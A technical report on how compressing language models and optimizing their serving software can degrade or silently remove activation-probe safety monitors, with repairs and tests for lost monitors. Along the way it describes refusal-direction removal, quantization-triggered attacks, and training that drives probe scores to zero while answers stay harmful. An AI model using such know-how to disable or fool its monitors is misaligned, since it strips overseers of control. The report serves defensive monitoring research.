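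The choice of test matters as much as the choice of method. Kharinaev and colleagues included an "abliterated" Llama, a version with its refusal direction removed, and the linguists judged 37% of its answers unsafe. Yet it scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, the same as the original model. A monitor that read only the refusal direction would have no signal in this model, and a developer who relied on SafetyBench would not notice the problem.

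The measured effect of compression can also depend on the language of the test. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), quantization changed models' responses to harmful instructions less in English than in other languages.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara examined whether the usual short tests miss bias in longer answers. The main experiment used versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B quantized to as little as about one bit per weight. At every quantization level, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions.

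Ferrara then asked open-ended questions in eight languages, such as how to handle tenants who are late with rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. According to an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, 23.8% of the model's answers contained an unprompted stereotype at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit.

These figures show that the short tests miss a lot of bias, but they do not show that compression caused it. The rate hardly changes between 2 bits and 1 bit, and the independent scores cover only models at 4 bits and below, so they cannot be compared with the uncompressed model. The rate did rise steadily, from 4.2% to 7.8%, when scored by a smaller judge from the Qwen family, but that judge's ratings were uncorrelated with those of two independent judges in a validation test. Ferrara therefore treats the increase as provisional. The best evidence for it comes from another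 benchmark, CEB, where the independent judge found bias in 13.5% of answers at 4 bits and 23.0% at 2 bits, with about 960 answers at each level.

Ferrara explains why some behaviours should survive rounding better than others. A model chooses between continuations by comparing their scores, and rounding shifts the gap between those scores, called the margin. If the shift is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a choice with margin m flips with probability

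P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

Each bit removed roughly doubles σ, the standard deviation of the noise that quantization adds to a decision's margin. If σ is 1, a refusal with a margin of 4 flips about 0.003% of the time, and a decision not to volunteer a stereotype, with a margin of 1, flips 16% of the time. Removing one more bit raises these rates to 2.3% and 31%. Safety training probably gives refusals of obviously harmful requests a wide margin. This account fits the stable refusals and the finding that uncertain answers flip most, but it predicts a rise in stereotypes that the independent judge did not find on the main benchmark.

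### From outputs to monitors

The same reasoning suggests how a monitor could fail while the model's outputs look unchanged. Every rounding error changes the activations, but the answer changes only when a shift is large enough to alter the choice of a token. The monitor's decision changes when a shift moves its score across the threshold, and the requests closest to that threshold are not necessarily the ones on which the model's choice of token was close.

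Folding a rotation into the weights of a full-precision model would not change its result on any test in this section, but a frozen probe on its residual stream would fail. Rounding can cause a subtler mismatch between outputs and internals. In the 7-bit Gemma 2 2B, features degraded without any rise in perplexity.

The October 2026 submission on frozen harm probes found that outputs can also get worse while a probe keeps working. Distillation on harmless data can likewise weaken refusals while much of the gap between harmful and harmless activations remains.

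A safety test on outputs therefore can't replace a test of the monitor. Poor results are still a useful warning, because severe compression can damage both the outputs and the monitor, as it did in the pruned Llama on which truth probes lost accuracy. Good results are much weaker evidence that the monitor still works, especially if they come from short English prompts.

Ferrara argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) that an evaluation is valid only for the version of the model that was tested. The same applies to a monitor. A version's name may not identify it precisely enough. For example, one "2-bit" Qwen build in *QuantiBias* used 2.8 bits per weight, and two identical files can run at different precision on different serving software. Testing the final version also matters for security, because an attacker can prepare a model whose harmful behaviour appears only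 after quantization.

Output tests do help a developer decide how good the monitor needs to be. If the model's refusals and the monitor's errors are independent, then

harmful requests that succeed = share the model answers × share the monitor misses

In *UniComp*, the original Llama failed to refuse 13% of misuse requests, and the depth-pruned model failed to refuse 64%. If a monitor caught half of the requests each model failed to refuse, about 6.5% of all misuse requests would succeed with the original model and 32% with the pruned one. If compression also reduced the monitor's recall to 30%, about 45% would succeed with the pruned model. The monitor would have to catch about 90% of the harmful requests to bring the pruned model's rate back down to 6.5%.

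It is probably too optimistic to assume that a compressed model and its monitor fail independently. The monitor may use the same internal signal that the model uses to refuse, so it may be most likely to miss the harmful requests that the compressed model wrongly answers. The monitor's recall over all harmful prompts would then overstate the protection, and a developer should also measure recall on the harmful prompts that the compressed model answers.

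## Repairing monitors and compressing models with the monitor in view

A developer whose monitor has degraded can either repair the monitor or compress the model again in a way that preserves the signal the monitor reads. Repairing the monitor takes less effort and has better evidence behind it, though most of that evidence comes from fine-tuned models. Protective compression methods exist for pruning, quantization and distillation, but most aim to keep the model refusing harmful requests, not to keep a monitor accurate.

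### Realigning activations without labels

Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through the original and updated models and recorded both sets of activations at the monitored layer. Each prompt therefore gave a pair of activations, one old and one new. Duan fitted a matrix A that converts the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, then applied the frozen probe to the converted activations:

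score = w·(A·x) + b

One map serves every monitor at that layer.

Duan tested this on 216 combinations of probe and fine-tuning update. In 105, the probe had lost too little AUC to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or returned to an AUC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the typical results were much better. Realignment brought the fragile personal-data probes back to an AUC of between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmful-request probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best label-free results for each update, so they may be slightly optimistic.

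Duan ran two controls. One paired each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt, and the other replaced A with a random rotation. As expected, both left the probes much worse than no repair, so the improvement came from the real correspondence between the two models.

The earlier two-coordinate example, with harmless requests around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 0), shows why this fixes drift. Suppose an update rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (2, 0.5) becomes (−0.5, 2). The old probe reads the first coordinate, so its AUC falls to chance. A, fitted on the paired activations, reverses the rotation. It maps (−0.5, 2) back to (2, 0.5), and the AUC returns to its original 0.92.

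Realignment can't restore information that compression has erased. If compression moves the harmful cloud to (0.2, 0) and leaves its spread at 1, the AUC falls to 0.56. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten would return the centre to (2, 0) but also increase the spread to 10, so the AUC would stay at 0.56. A linear probe applied after a linear map is still a linear probe on the compressed model's activations, so it can't separate the classes better than the best linear probe trained directly on them.

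The map adds no work at run time, because w·(A·x) equals (Aᵀw)·x, and the developer can store Aᵀw as the new weights. If the developer fits A by least squares, training a linear probe to reproduce the old probe's scores would give the same weights. In effect, the original model and its probe label the prompts, so the repaired probe will tend to inherit the old one's mistakes, such as a reliance on trigger words. The developer must also still have the original model.

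Duan did not test realignment on pruned models. The closest evidence is the October 2026 submission on frozen harm probes, in which correcting only for the change in average activations recovered most of the recall lost after 2:4 pruning. Realignment might even beat some refitted probes on models with a weakened truth signal, though nobody appears to have tried this. After pruning, new logistic-regression probes on Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on negated statements about cities, although the activations still separated true from false. A realigned probe would start from the direction that had worked across topics before pruning.

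The map doesn't have to be square, so the same idea could help with a narrower student. Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients, and added a constant offset, which also corrects a uniform shift. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a learned linear map to move probes from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to the 160-million-parameter one. It also transferred directions that change the language of a model's answers. The directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, so a developer should check each monitor separately.

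### Costlier repairs

Duan arranged the repairs in order of cost, with three further steps in case realignment failed.

| Repair | What the developer needs | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free realignment | both models and unlabeled prompts | activations that have turned, stretched or shifted |
| Resetting the threshold | harmless prompts | scores that have moved but kept their order |
| Small head on a few labels | a few labelled prompts | modest changes in how the scores relate to the property |
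| Full retraining | a labelled training set | any change that leaves the property readable by a probe |

No probe in the experiment needed the last three steps, but developers may still need to reset their thresholds, because Duan judged the repairs by AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, attackers fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each. Frozen probes kept AUCs of 0.75 to 0.995 across 72 tests, but their accuracy at the original threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of the tests. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts gave accuracies from 45% to 97% in the four models tested, so it was not always enough.

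Resetting a strict threshold also takes a fair amount of data. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% false-positive rate leaves only ten prompts above the threshold, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

A head is a small classifier that the developer fits on top of existing outputs. For example, the developer could fit only the weights given to the old probes at four layers. The head has to be small because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 50 examples perfectly even if the labels are wrong.

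Full retraining comes last in this order because it needs the most labels, but a developer who kept the original labeled training text already has them. Google's cyberattack probes needed only 3,175 training prompts, which a compressed model can process quickly. Retraining also works without the original model. Realignment is more useful to someone who received a probe without its training data or who can't store dangerous examples.

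### Pruning some layers less than others

Repairs can't recover information that pruning has erased, so Fu and colleagues tried to prune less where the truth signal is strongest. Wanda removes the same share of weights from every layer. Their simplest alternative measures how well each layer separates true from false statements and removes fewer weights from the layers that separate them best. It keeps each layer's sparsity within a narrow band around the overall target of 50%.

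This did slightly worse than Wanda with all four kinds of probe. It protected the middle layers, where the probe reads, by pruning the early layers more. The middle layers depend on the early layers' output, so damage to the early layers can weaken the truth signal before it reaches the probe. OWL, an existing method, instead counts the weights in each layer whose Wanda score is more than five times the layer's average, and prunes layers with many such outliers less. It kept many more of the early layers' weights.

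The researchers combined the two in a method called TPLO:

1. Calculate the share of weights to keep in each layer from its separability.
2. In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, replace these shares with OWL's.
3. Shift all the shares by the same amount so that they again average 50%. If they average 52%, for example, subtract two points from every layer.
4. Within each layer, remove the weights with the lowest Wanda scores.

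The table gives the average accuracy of probes refitted after each kind of pruning. The last column uses calibration data that include text about common misconceptions.

| Probe | Unpruned | Wanda | Separability only | OWL | TPLO | TPLO with truthfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 79.9% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| Mass mean | 90.2% | 74.9% | 74.2% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 78.6% |
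| Contrast-consistent search | 82.2% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 57.3% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Truth and polarity | 93.2% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 88.7% |

TPLO recovered between a fifth and a third of the accuracy lost under Wanda, with no increase in perplexity. Much of this recovery came from OWL, which uses no information about truth. For the truth-and-polarity probe, OWL alone recovered 2.2 points and TPLO recovered 2.3. A developer could get much of the benefit by using OWL to spread the pruning more sensibly, without choosing a property to protect.

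The truthfulness data helped inconsistently. Across the four pruning methods and four probes, average accuracy rose in six cases and fell in ten, and never changed by more than 1.6 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that the weights Wanda preserves matter mainly for syntax rather than truthfulness. The truth-and-polarity probe gained 0.8 points under TPLO, giving the best result in the table, but one gain among mixed results is weak evidence that the data helps.

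### Restoring the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili edited pruned models to strengthen refusal. They took the refusal direction r from the original model and changed the weight matrices that write to the residual stream in the layer where they had found it:

W_new = W + α · r(rᵀW)

The product rᵀW measures how much each input to the matrix contributes along r. Adding it back multiplies the output's component along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. For example, if r has length 10 and α is 0.01, that component doubles. The edit amplifies whatever refusal signal the pruned layer still produces, so it can't help if pruning has removed that signal entirely.

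Attacks became less successful in most tests, but the size of the improvement varied. In the version of Llama 2 pruned with Wanda on general instructions, attacks that add an optimized suffix had succeeded 24% of the time. The edit cut this by 41%, to about 14%, compared with 9% before pruning. In the magnitude-pruned version, the edit cut compliance with plain harmful requests by a fifth, from 60% to about 48%, which is still three times the original rate. Some large percentage reductions are based on very few cases, such as a 33% reduction for Llama 3 that started from four successful attacks in 100.

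Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most two points. The main drawback is some lost compression, because the added matrix fills in zeros in the edited layer. Filling in those zeros would also break a 2:4 pattern there, so the layer's edited matrices would lose their speed advantage.

Restoring refusal may not keep a monitor accurate. The edit amplifies everything the layer writes along r, for both harmless and harmful prompts. A probe that reads this direction may still rank prompts correctly, but its scores will be on a different scale and its threshold may be wrong. Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal after the edit, but they did not test a frozen probe. Realignment, by contrast, can restore a monitor while the model continues to answer harmful requests.

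*SafeStart* (2026) shows that a small shift in activations can change a model's behaviour. It concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Using fewer experts per token saves computation. In two such models, this moved the activations for over 95% of the tested refusals towards the harmless side of the refusal direction, and the models no longer refused some of the requests. The average shift was only 4% to 7% of the distance between harmful and harmless prompts.

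A 7% shift would barely affect a monitor. If only the harmful prompts moved, a probe's AUC would fall from 0.93 to about 0.92. The prompts that the models stopped refusing had moved no further than the others, so the size of the shift could not have predicted which refusals would be lost. Restoring the refusal direction in a band of middle layers offset the change, but restoring random directions did not.

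### Putting safety into the compression objective

Other methods change what compression tries to preserve. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, put a probe directly into the quantization loss. They train a linear probe on every layer of a safety-trained model. After someone has fine-tuned that model, they quantize it and adjust settings such as the point at which large weights are clipped. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any change in a layer's output. For harmful prompts, it is

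loss = λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

This term falls as the probe's score rises, so minimizing it pushes harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of the boundary. The constant λ sets the term's weight relative to accuracy on harmless prompts.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on instruction data that was up to 20% harmful. Averaged over the different shares of harmful examples, the model's harmful score was 37.3% without a defence and 7.6% after 8-bit quantization with this loss. Average accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. Quantization can therefore restore some safe behaviour, at least in a model damaged by fine-tuning.

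*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim et al., 2025) uses output probabilities instead of a probe. Its loss pulls the quantized model towards the safety-tuned model and pushes it away from the base model, which had no safety training. The push applies only to the 500 tokens on which those two models differ most. Quantized with this loss to 4-bit weights and activations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5 for the best existing method and 62.6 before quantization.

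The SafetyBench result is weak evidence about refusals, because a Llama with its refusal direction removed scored as well as the original on that multiple-choice test. The method also learns rotations before it quantizes. If any of these rotations act on the residual stream, a frozen probe will read the wrong coordinates even if the model's outputs are safe.

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) scores the weights of vision-language models twice, once on ordinary data and once on harmful requests with correct refusals. It prunes using the scores from ordinary data, then restores removed weights that matter a lot for refusal and have some general use. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) also prunes with safety in mind, and reports that refusals on one test set rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. A pruned model can refuse more often than the original, but its activations will have changed, so a developer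 can't assume that the old monitor still works.

Developers usually retrain a model after removing layers, and the choice of data strongly affects how often the retrained model refuses prompts. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that removing layers cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%, depending on the model family. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety prompts reproduced this behaviour, while retraining on a mixture without safety prompts produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

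Distillation can also transfer safe behaviour deliberately. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a student write its own answers to safety prompts while a teacher, trained for safety from the start, supplied next-token probabilities at every step. This corrects the student on text it would produce itself. Fine-tuning the student on mathematics afterwards raised the success rate of attacks by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a similar model that had received only ordinary safety training. Like the other output-based methods, this one does not constrain the student's activations. Budathoki and colleagues leave open whether distillation can preserve the geometry of refusal without explicit safety training.

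### Spreading refusal over more neurons

A signal that depends on a few neurons is easier to remove than one that depends on many. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, train models to spread refusal more widely. They first estimate how much the model's loss on refusals would rise if each neuron were switched off, which to a first approximation is

importance = max(0, −activation × gradient of the refusal loss)

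They then switch off the 8,000 most important neurons, randomly switch off 15% of the rest at each training step, and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. The training also includes harmless requests. Afterwards, they switch all the neurons back on.

The researchers tested the retraining method against attackers who prune the neurons that support refusal. Under the strongest attack, the original Qwen2.5 7B answered 279 of 313 harmful prompts, while the retrained model answered 9. *Mask2Shield* (2026) uses a similar method that masks the main safety dimensions while the model learns to refuse.

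Ordinary pruning doesn't target safety neurons, so a model that withstands these attacks should also keep refusing after milder compression. The same redundancy might help a monitor. If ten neurons contribute equally to the gap between harmful and harmless activations and pruning removes two, 80% of the gap remains, whereas pruning could erase a gap that depends on one neuron. But the experiments tested the model's answers, not the accuracy of probes, and spreading refusal across many neurons may not make the model's representations of deception or personal data more robust. The retraining is a form of fine-tuning, so the developer should build the monitor afterwards.

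### When a probe becomes a training target

Optimizing a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable, an example of Goodhart's law. A probe measures one direction among thousands, and training can change the score without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if a loss rewards low harmfulness scores, the model could subtract a constant along w before the monitored layer and add it back afterwards. This would lower every score without changing the answers.

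*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models that complied with harmful requests, using a probe's score as the training signal. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the answers remained harmful. Updating the probes during training made harmful answers much less common, although many were replaced by disrupted text rather than clear refusals. The training did not erase the signal, since new probes trained on the finished models detected harmfulness with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models.

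Leaving probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will keep working either. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a small Gemma model to prefer less toxic answers, as judged by either a probe or a text classifier. Probes refitted afterwards had an AUC of 0.926 when a probe had been the judge, but only 0.770 when the classifier had. They ran each condition once, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

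The objection is stronger the more the probe guides the compression. TPLO uses only one separability figure per layer to decide how much to prune, which leaves little room to exploit a probe's weaknesses. *Q-realign* directly optimizes the scores of specific probes, so good scores from those probes are weak evidence that a monitor works. The reduction in harmful answers is better evidence that *Q-realign* improved safety, but it doesn't show that a monitor works.

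A less risky objective would train the compressed model to reproduce the original probe scores on both harmful and harmless prompts, instead of pushing the scores in a preferred direction. The model could still match the scores on the calibration prompts and fail to match them on others. Whatever the objective, the developer should hold out some prompts and at least one independently trained probe from compression and use them to check the result.

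## How software optimization can drop a monitor without an error

Retraining or realigning a probe helps only if the released software still runs it. Developers usually optimize the software that runs a compressed model, and optimization tools may skip or delete code that doesn't affect the model's answers. The documentation for PyTorch, the framework behind most open-weight language models, describes several ways this can happen to code attached to a model. No company is publicly known to have lost a deployed AI monitor this way, so the danger to monitors is an inference from how the tools work. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because such a loss causes no error and might never be noticed.

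### Hooks and extra outputs

A developer can attach a probe with a hook, which is a function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen layer finishes. PyTorch passes it the layer's inputs and output. This simplified hook scores the output of layer 17 and stores the score in a list:

```
def monitor(layer, inputs, output):
    scores.append(dot(w, output) + b)

model.layers[17].register_forward_hook(monitor)
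```

Alternatively, the developer can rewrite the model to return the score with its answer. This takes more work because every program that calls the model then has to handle two outputs.

A hook leaves the model's code unchanged, but it is easier to lose than an edit to that code. It belongs to the model object in memory, and PyTorch's standard weight files don't contain it, so anyone who loads the compressed weights into a new program has to attach it again. A compression tool may also replace a layer with a new object and leave the hook on the old one. If the developer has removed layers, a hook attached to layer 17 by number may end up on the wrong layer.

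Whether a hook runs also depends on how other code calls the layer. `layer(x)` runs the layer's hooks and its `forward` method, which does the computation, but `layer.forward(x)` skips the hooks. PyTorch's compiler originally called `forward` directly, until PyTorch's *Support nn.Module forward hooks in torchdynamo* changed it to use `layer(x)`.

### Hooks under torch.compile

That compiler, torch.compile, speeds up a model by tracing it. It follows the model's Python code once, records the numerical operations as a graph, and generates faster code for them, which later calls reuse. To check that this code is still valid, it can install guards, which are conditions it tests before each call. If a guard fails, torch.compile traces the model again.

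Early versions of torch.compile ignored hooks entirely, as Constable (2023) explains in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*. In the text for release 2.14, Constable writes that a hook should work if the developer installs it before compiling and doesn't change it afterward. By default, however, torch.compile installs no guards to detect changes to hooks, because testing the guards takes time. If a developer adds a monitor as a hook after compilation, the compiled model may keep running without it.

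Constable describes the opposite behaviour in another version of the page, *PyTorch 2.0 nn.Module Support*, where guards detect added and removed hooks and trigger a new compilation. That version appears in a preview of PyTorch's development documentation and in a copy of Constable's page in Google's Android source code. The numbered releases consistently describe the weaker behaviour:

| Source | Does torch.compile detect later changes to hooks? |
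|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.1 documentation | not by default |
| PyTorch 2.6 settings file | not by default |
| PyTorch 2.8 documentation | not by default |
| Constable, 2.11 documentation | not by default |
| Constable, 2.14 documentation | not by default |
| Constable, unnumbered development version | yes |

The table may oversimplify the real behaviour. A comment in the 2.6 settings file labels the missing hook guards "unsafe", but a separate setting that checks the contents of layers is on by default, so that release might detect some changes anyway. A developer can turn hook guards on by setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to False. Attaching the monitor before compiling, and recompiling after any change to the monitor, is safer still.

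PyTorch's developers knew about this risk when they chose the default. In *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default*, they wrote that skipping the guards "leaves silent correctness issues" if users change their hooks later. They added a warning for hooks installed before compilation, which is the supported case, but had no way to warn about hooks installed afterwards. Users would therefore have seen a warning only when their monitor worked.

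torch.compile could also drop a hook after running it once. For some common layers, it put a call to the whole layer into its graph without first tracing the layer's Python code. According to PyTorch's *Graph-break on allowed modules if they have hooks*, hooks on these layers fired during a later tracing step but were missing from the compiled program. If a hook did arithmetic, the compiled program could keep the arithmetic and lose the rest of the hook. A developer who printed a message from the monitor would have seen it during compilation and might have concluded that the monitor worked. PyTorch's developers fixed this by running these layers outside the compiled graph when they have hooks, which is slower.

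The problem also affected TorchScript, a PyTorch compiler older than torch.compile, which did not support hooks in 2019. In the forum thread *Register_forward_hook is not supported on ScriptModules*, a user who tried to add a hook to an already compiled model received an error. Attaching the hook before compiling was more dangerous. In an example from a reply, the original model still called the hook, but the compiled copy skipped it without an error.

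### Serving engines

Companies often run language models on a serving engine, a program that handles many users' requests at once. vLLM is a widely used open-source engine. According to vLLM's *torch.compile integration*, it uses torch.compile by default and finishes compiling before it serves any requests.

In its usual compilation modes, vLLM also discards torch.compile's guards so that later requests never trigger a new compilation. An optional setting keeps guards on input sizes but not on hooks, so turning on PyTorch's hook guards would probably not help. The documentation doesn't discuss monitors, but this design implies that a hook added after the first compilation would normally have no effect until someone recompiled the model.

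vLLM also uses CUDA graphs, which are recordings of operations on an Nvidia GPU. Replaying a recording is fast because the computer doesn't have to run the Python code that originally launched those operations. A hook that copies scores into a Python list could therefore run while the engine makes the recording and never run during replay. Because vLLM replays a recording only when it has one for the current batch size, a hook on a similar engine that used CUDA graphs without torch.compile might work at some batch sizes and fail at others. A test on a single long prompt could then miss the failure. NVIDIA's *Torch Compile & Piecewise CUDA Graph* describes the same combination of compilation and recordings as an option in TensorRT LLM, another serving engine.

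Some mistakes do cause an error. For example, a developer might try to store the score in one of the model's buffers, which are arrays kept alongside the weights. If vLLM detects the model changing a buffer while CUDA graphs are on, it can stop and report that this would cause "silent errors".

A developer can avoid hooks by using a feature designed to read activations. Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has been able to save the activations of chosen layers, as Schmitt-Ulms describes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. Its developers intend the feature mainly for training other models and for offline analysis, so it may not suit a monitor that has to stop an answer midway. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* also notes that activations saved from the last layer have not gone through the model's final normalization, so a probe trained on normalized activations would give misleading scores. A separate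 plugin, *vLLM Hook*, lists safety guardrails among its example uses.

### Dead-code elimination

Even a monitor that the compiler has traced correctly can disappear later during dead-code elimination, which removes computations whose results a program never uses. The PyTorch toolkit torch.fx, which records models as graphs and transforms them, does this with the function `eliminate_dead_code`. According to the documentation, the function decides what to remove by counting how many other steps use each step's result and checking whether the step has a side effect, such as writing to a file.

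Consider a two-layer model with a probe on the first layer. The developer has written the probe into the model but returns only the logits (the model's raw scores):

```
h       = layer_1(x)
logits  = layer_2(h)
product = dot(w, h)
score   = product + b
alarm   = score > 0
return logits
```

Suppose a harmful request gives h = (2, 1), and the probe has w = (3, −1) and b = −2. The product is 5 and the score is 3, so `alarm` is true. But no later step uses `alarm`, so the optimizer removes it. That leaves `score` without a user, so it goes too, followed by `product`. The optimizer keeps `h` because the second layer needs it:

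```
h      = layer_1(x)
logits = layer_2(h)
return logits
```

Because the optimizer worked correctly, the original and optimized versions return identical logits for every input. A developer could compare their answers on a million prompts and find no difference. Quantization, by contrast, changes the outputs at least slightly.

If the last line were `return logits, score`, the optimizer would keep both `score` and `product`. It would still remove `alarm`, so the calling program would have to compare the score with the threshold. That program would also have to keep requesting the second output. If an engineer later exports a version that returns only the logits, the score becomes dead code again.

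TorchScript's optimizer reaches the same result by working backwards from the return step. The code in PyTorch's *dead_code_elimination.cpp* marks every step that the output needs or that has side effects, then deletes the rest. The settings file for PyTorch 2.6 lists dead-code elimination as always on in torch.compile.

torch.fx may remove the score even if the program sends it to a log. Writing to a log is a side effect, which should protect the score, but PyTorch's developers warn that torch.fx often fails to recognize side effects and describe its coverage as "very bad". They advise against using its dead-code elimination unless every step in the graph only computes a result from its inputs, or the developer supplies a custom test for side effects. Developers can also use *torch.fx.node.has_side_effect* to register a function that the optimizer must keep, although PyTorch recommends a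 newer system for new operators.

Another option is to hide the monitor's code from the compiler. In the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a user wanted hooks that the compiler would neither analyse nor optimize away. Excluding them from compilation worked, and a reply suggested wrapping them as custom operators for better speed. An excluded hook should cause an error in vLLM, because vLLM compiles the model as one unbroken graph. A custom operator should compile, but the optimizer may treat it as dead code unless the developer returns its result or declares its side effect.

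Tracing a model while its monitor is off can also leave the monitor out of the traced graph permanently. Suppose the model's code contains the line `if self.monitor_on:` before the probe, and an engineer turns the monitor off to measure the model's speed. If torch.fx traces the model then, it follows only the "off" path, so the graph has no probe, and turning the setting back on doesn't add one. PyTorch's documentation shows this with an optional ReLU, which is missing from a trace made with its setting off.

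A line such as `if score > 0: stop()` fails more visibly. Its outcome depends on the user's input, which isn't available during tracing, so torch.fx raises an error. An engineer might delete the line to get rid of the error, and dead-code elimination could then remove the score as well.

### The precedent in ordinary compilers

Compilers for ordinary software have removed security code in the same way for decades. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) named the problem in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. An optimization can preserve a program's results and still break a security guarantee that the programmer wrote into the source code, because the standard definition of correctness covers those results but not what remains in memory or how long an operation takes.

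Their main examples include dead-store elimination, which removes writes to memory that the program never reads again. This C function checks a password and then tries to erase it:

```
int log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    read_password(password);
    int ok = check_password(password);
    memset(password, 0, sizeof password);
    return ok;
}
```

The second line reserves a 64-byte array in memory. The third puts the user's password in it, and the fourth stores whether the password is correct. The `memset` line overwrites all 64 bytes with zeros so the password doesn't stay in memory. The function then returns the result, and under the language's rules the array no longer exists.

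No valid C program can read the array after that point, so the compiler may delete the `memset` line as a wasted write. Logging in works as before, but the password may remain in memory, where an attacker could recover it through another bug.

Compilers have deleted security checks too. In 2009, this happened in a Linux network driver that contained code equivalent to these lines:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
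if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The second line checks whether the pointer `tun` is null, meaning that it points to no valid object. But the first line has already used the pointer, and the C language doesn't define what happens when a program uses a null one. The compiler GCC could therefore assume that `tun` was not null and remove the check. An attacker who could place data at address zero could then exploit the bug. The programmer's original mistake was to use the pointer too early, but the optimization removed the check that would have limited the damage.

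Developers can know about this problem and still fail to prevent it. Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, examined how 11 open-source security projects erased sensitive data. Four used methods that could fail, and another four had a special erasing function but did not use it consistently. These were security specialists protecting against a well-known optimization, so developers new to monitoring may well make similar mistakes.

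A monitor should be easier to protect from optimization than code that erases a password from memory. An ordinary program never uses the zeros written over the password, so an optimizer can remove the step that writes them, but a service can be built to require a monitor's score. If the service releases an answer only after receiving a new score for that request, losing the monitor will stop the service and operators will notice quickly. If it treats a missing score as zero, or acts only when a high score arrives, it will keep answering without a monitor.

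## Tests that reveal a lost or degraded monitor

No single test catches every way a monitor can fail, so developers need one kind of test for a monitor that isn't running and another for one that runs but reads the activations badly. A probe can perform perfectly on a researcher's copy of the model but be missing from the released software. A probe that is running can still flag an obvious request for a bomb recipe but miss half of the subtler requests it used to catch.

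### Trigger tests

A trigger test sends the deployed system a request that should set off the monitor, by the same route as a user's request, and checks that an alarm arrives. Without such a test, an absence of alarms is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), an audit of a different property of language models, accepts a clean result only if the audit also finds faults planted in the same loaded model. Without this rule, the paper would have reported three false clean results for models that had not loaded properly.

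*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) recommends asking whether any automated check can pass without running, and whether anyone has shown that it can fire in this run, on this machine. A trigger test on last month's build does not answer the second question.

The test also has to use the production settings. For example, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) gives code that uses a hook to read activations in the serving engine vLLM. The code turns off CUDA graphs, and the hook would not fire if they were on. A trigger test run with CUDA graphs off would pass even if the production service used them and never ran the monitor.

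One trigger is not enough if the monitor fails only for some requests. If it fails at random for 10% of them, a single trigger has a 90% chance of missing the problem. With 29 triggers, the chance that all of them miss it is below 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). But 29 copies of the same short prompt may all miss a failure that occurs only at certain batch sizes or prompt lengths, so the triggers should vary in both.

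The test should check that a trigger still raises an alarm and compare its score with its value before compression. If the score fell from 6 to 3, the trigger still exceeds a threshold of 2, but weaker attacks may not. The developer should also send a harmless request that must not raise an alarm, because a monitor that flags everything would pass every trigger test.

### A required score for every response

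*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release check that passed for about two weeks although part of it never ran. The check tested software that looks for specified conditions in sensor data. One section had run neither of its two tests for false alarms, and another had run only six of its eight tests. The check counted failures only among tests that had produced a result, so a section with no results had no failures and passed.

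Jeon made the program compare the number of tests run with the number expected, and added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure. The next run failed because the same tests were missing.

Alarm counts have the same weakness, because a monitor that produces no scores raises no alarms. The operator should compare the number of valid scores with the number of responses. If a service sends a million responses and records 940,000 valid scores, 60,000 responses went out unmonitored, even if the alarm rate among the rest looks normal.

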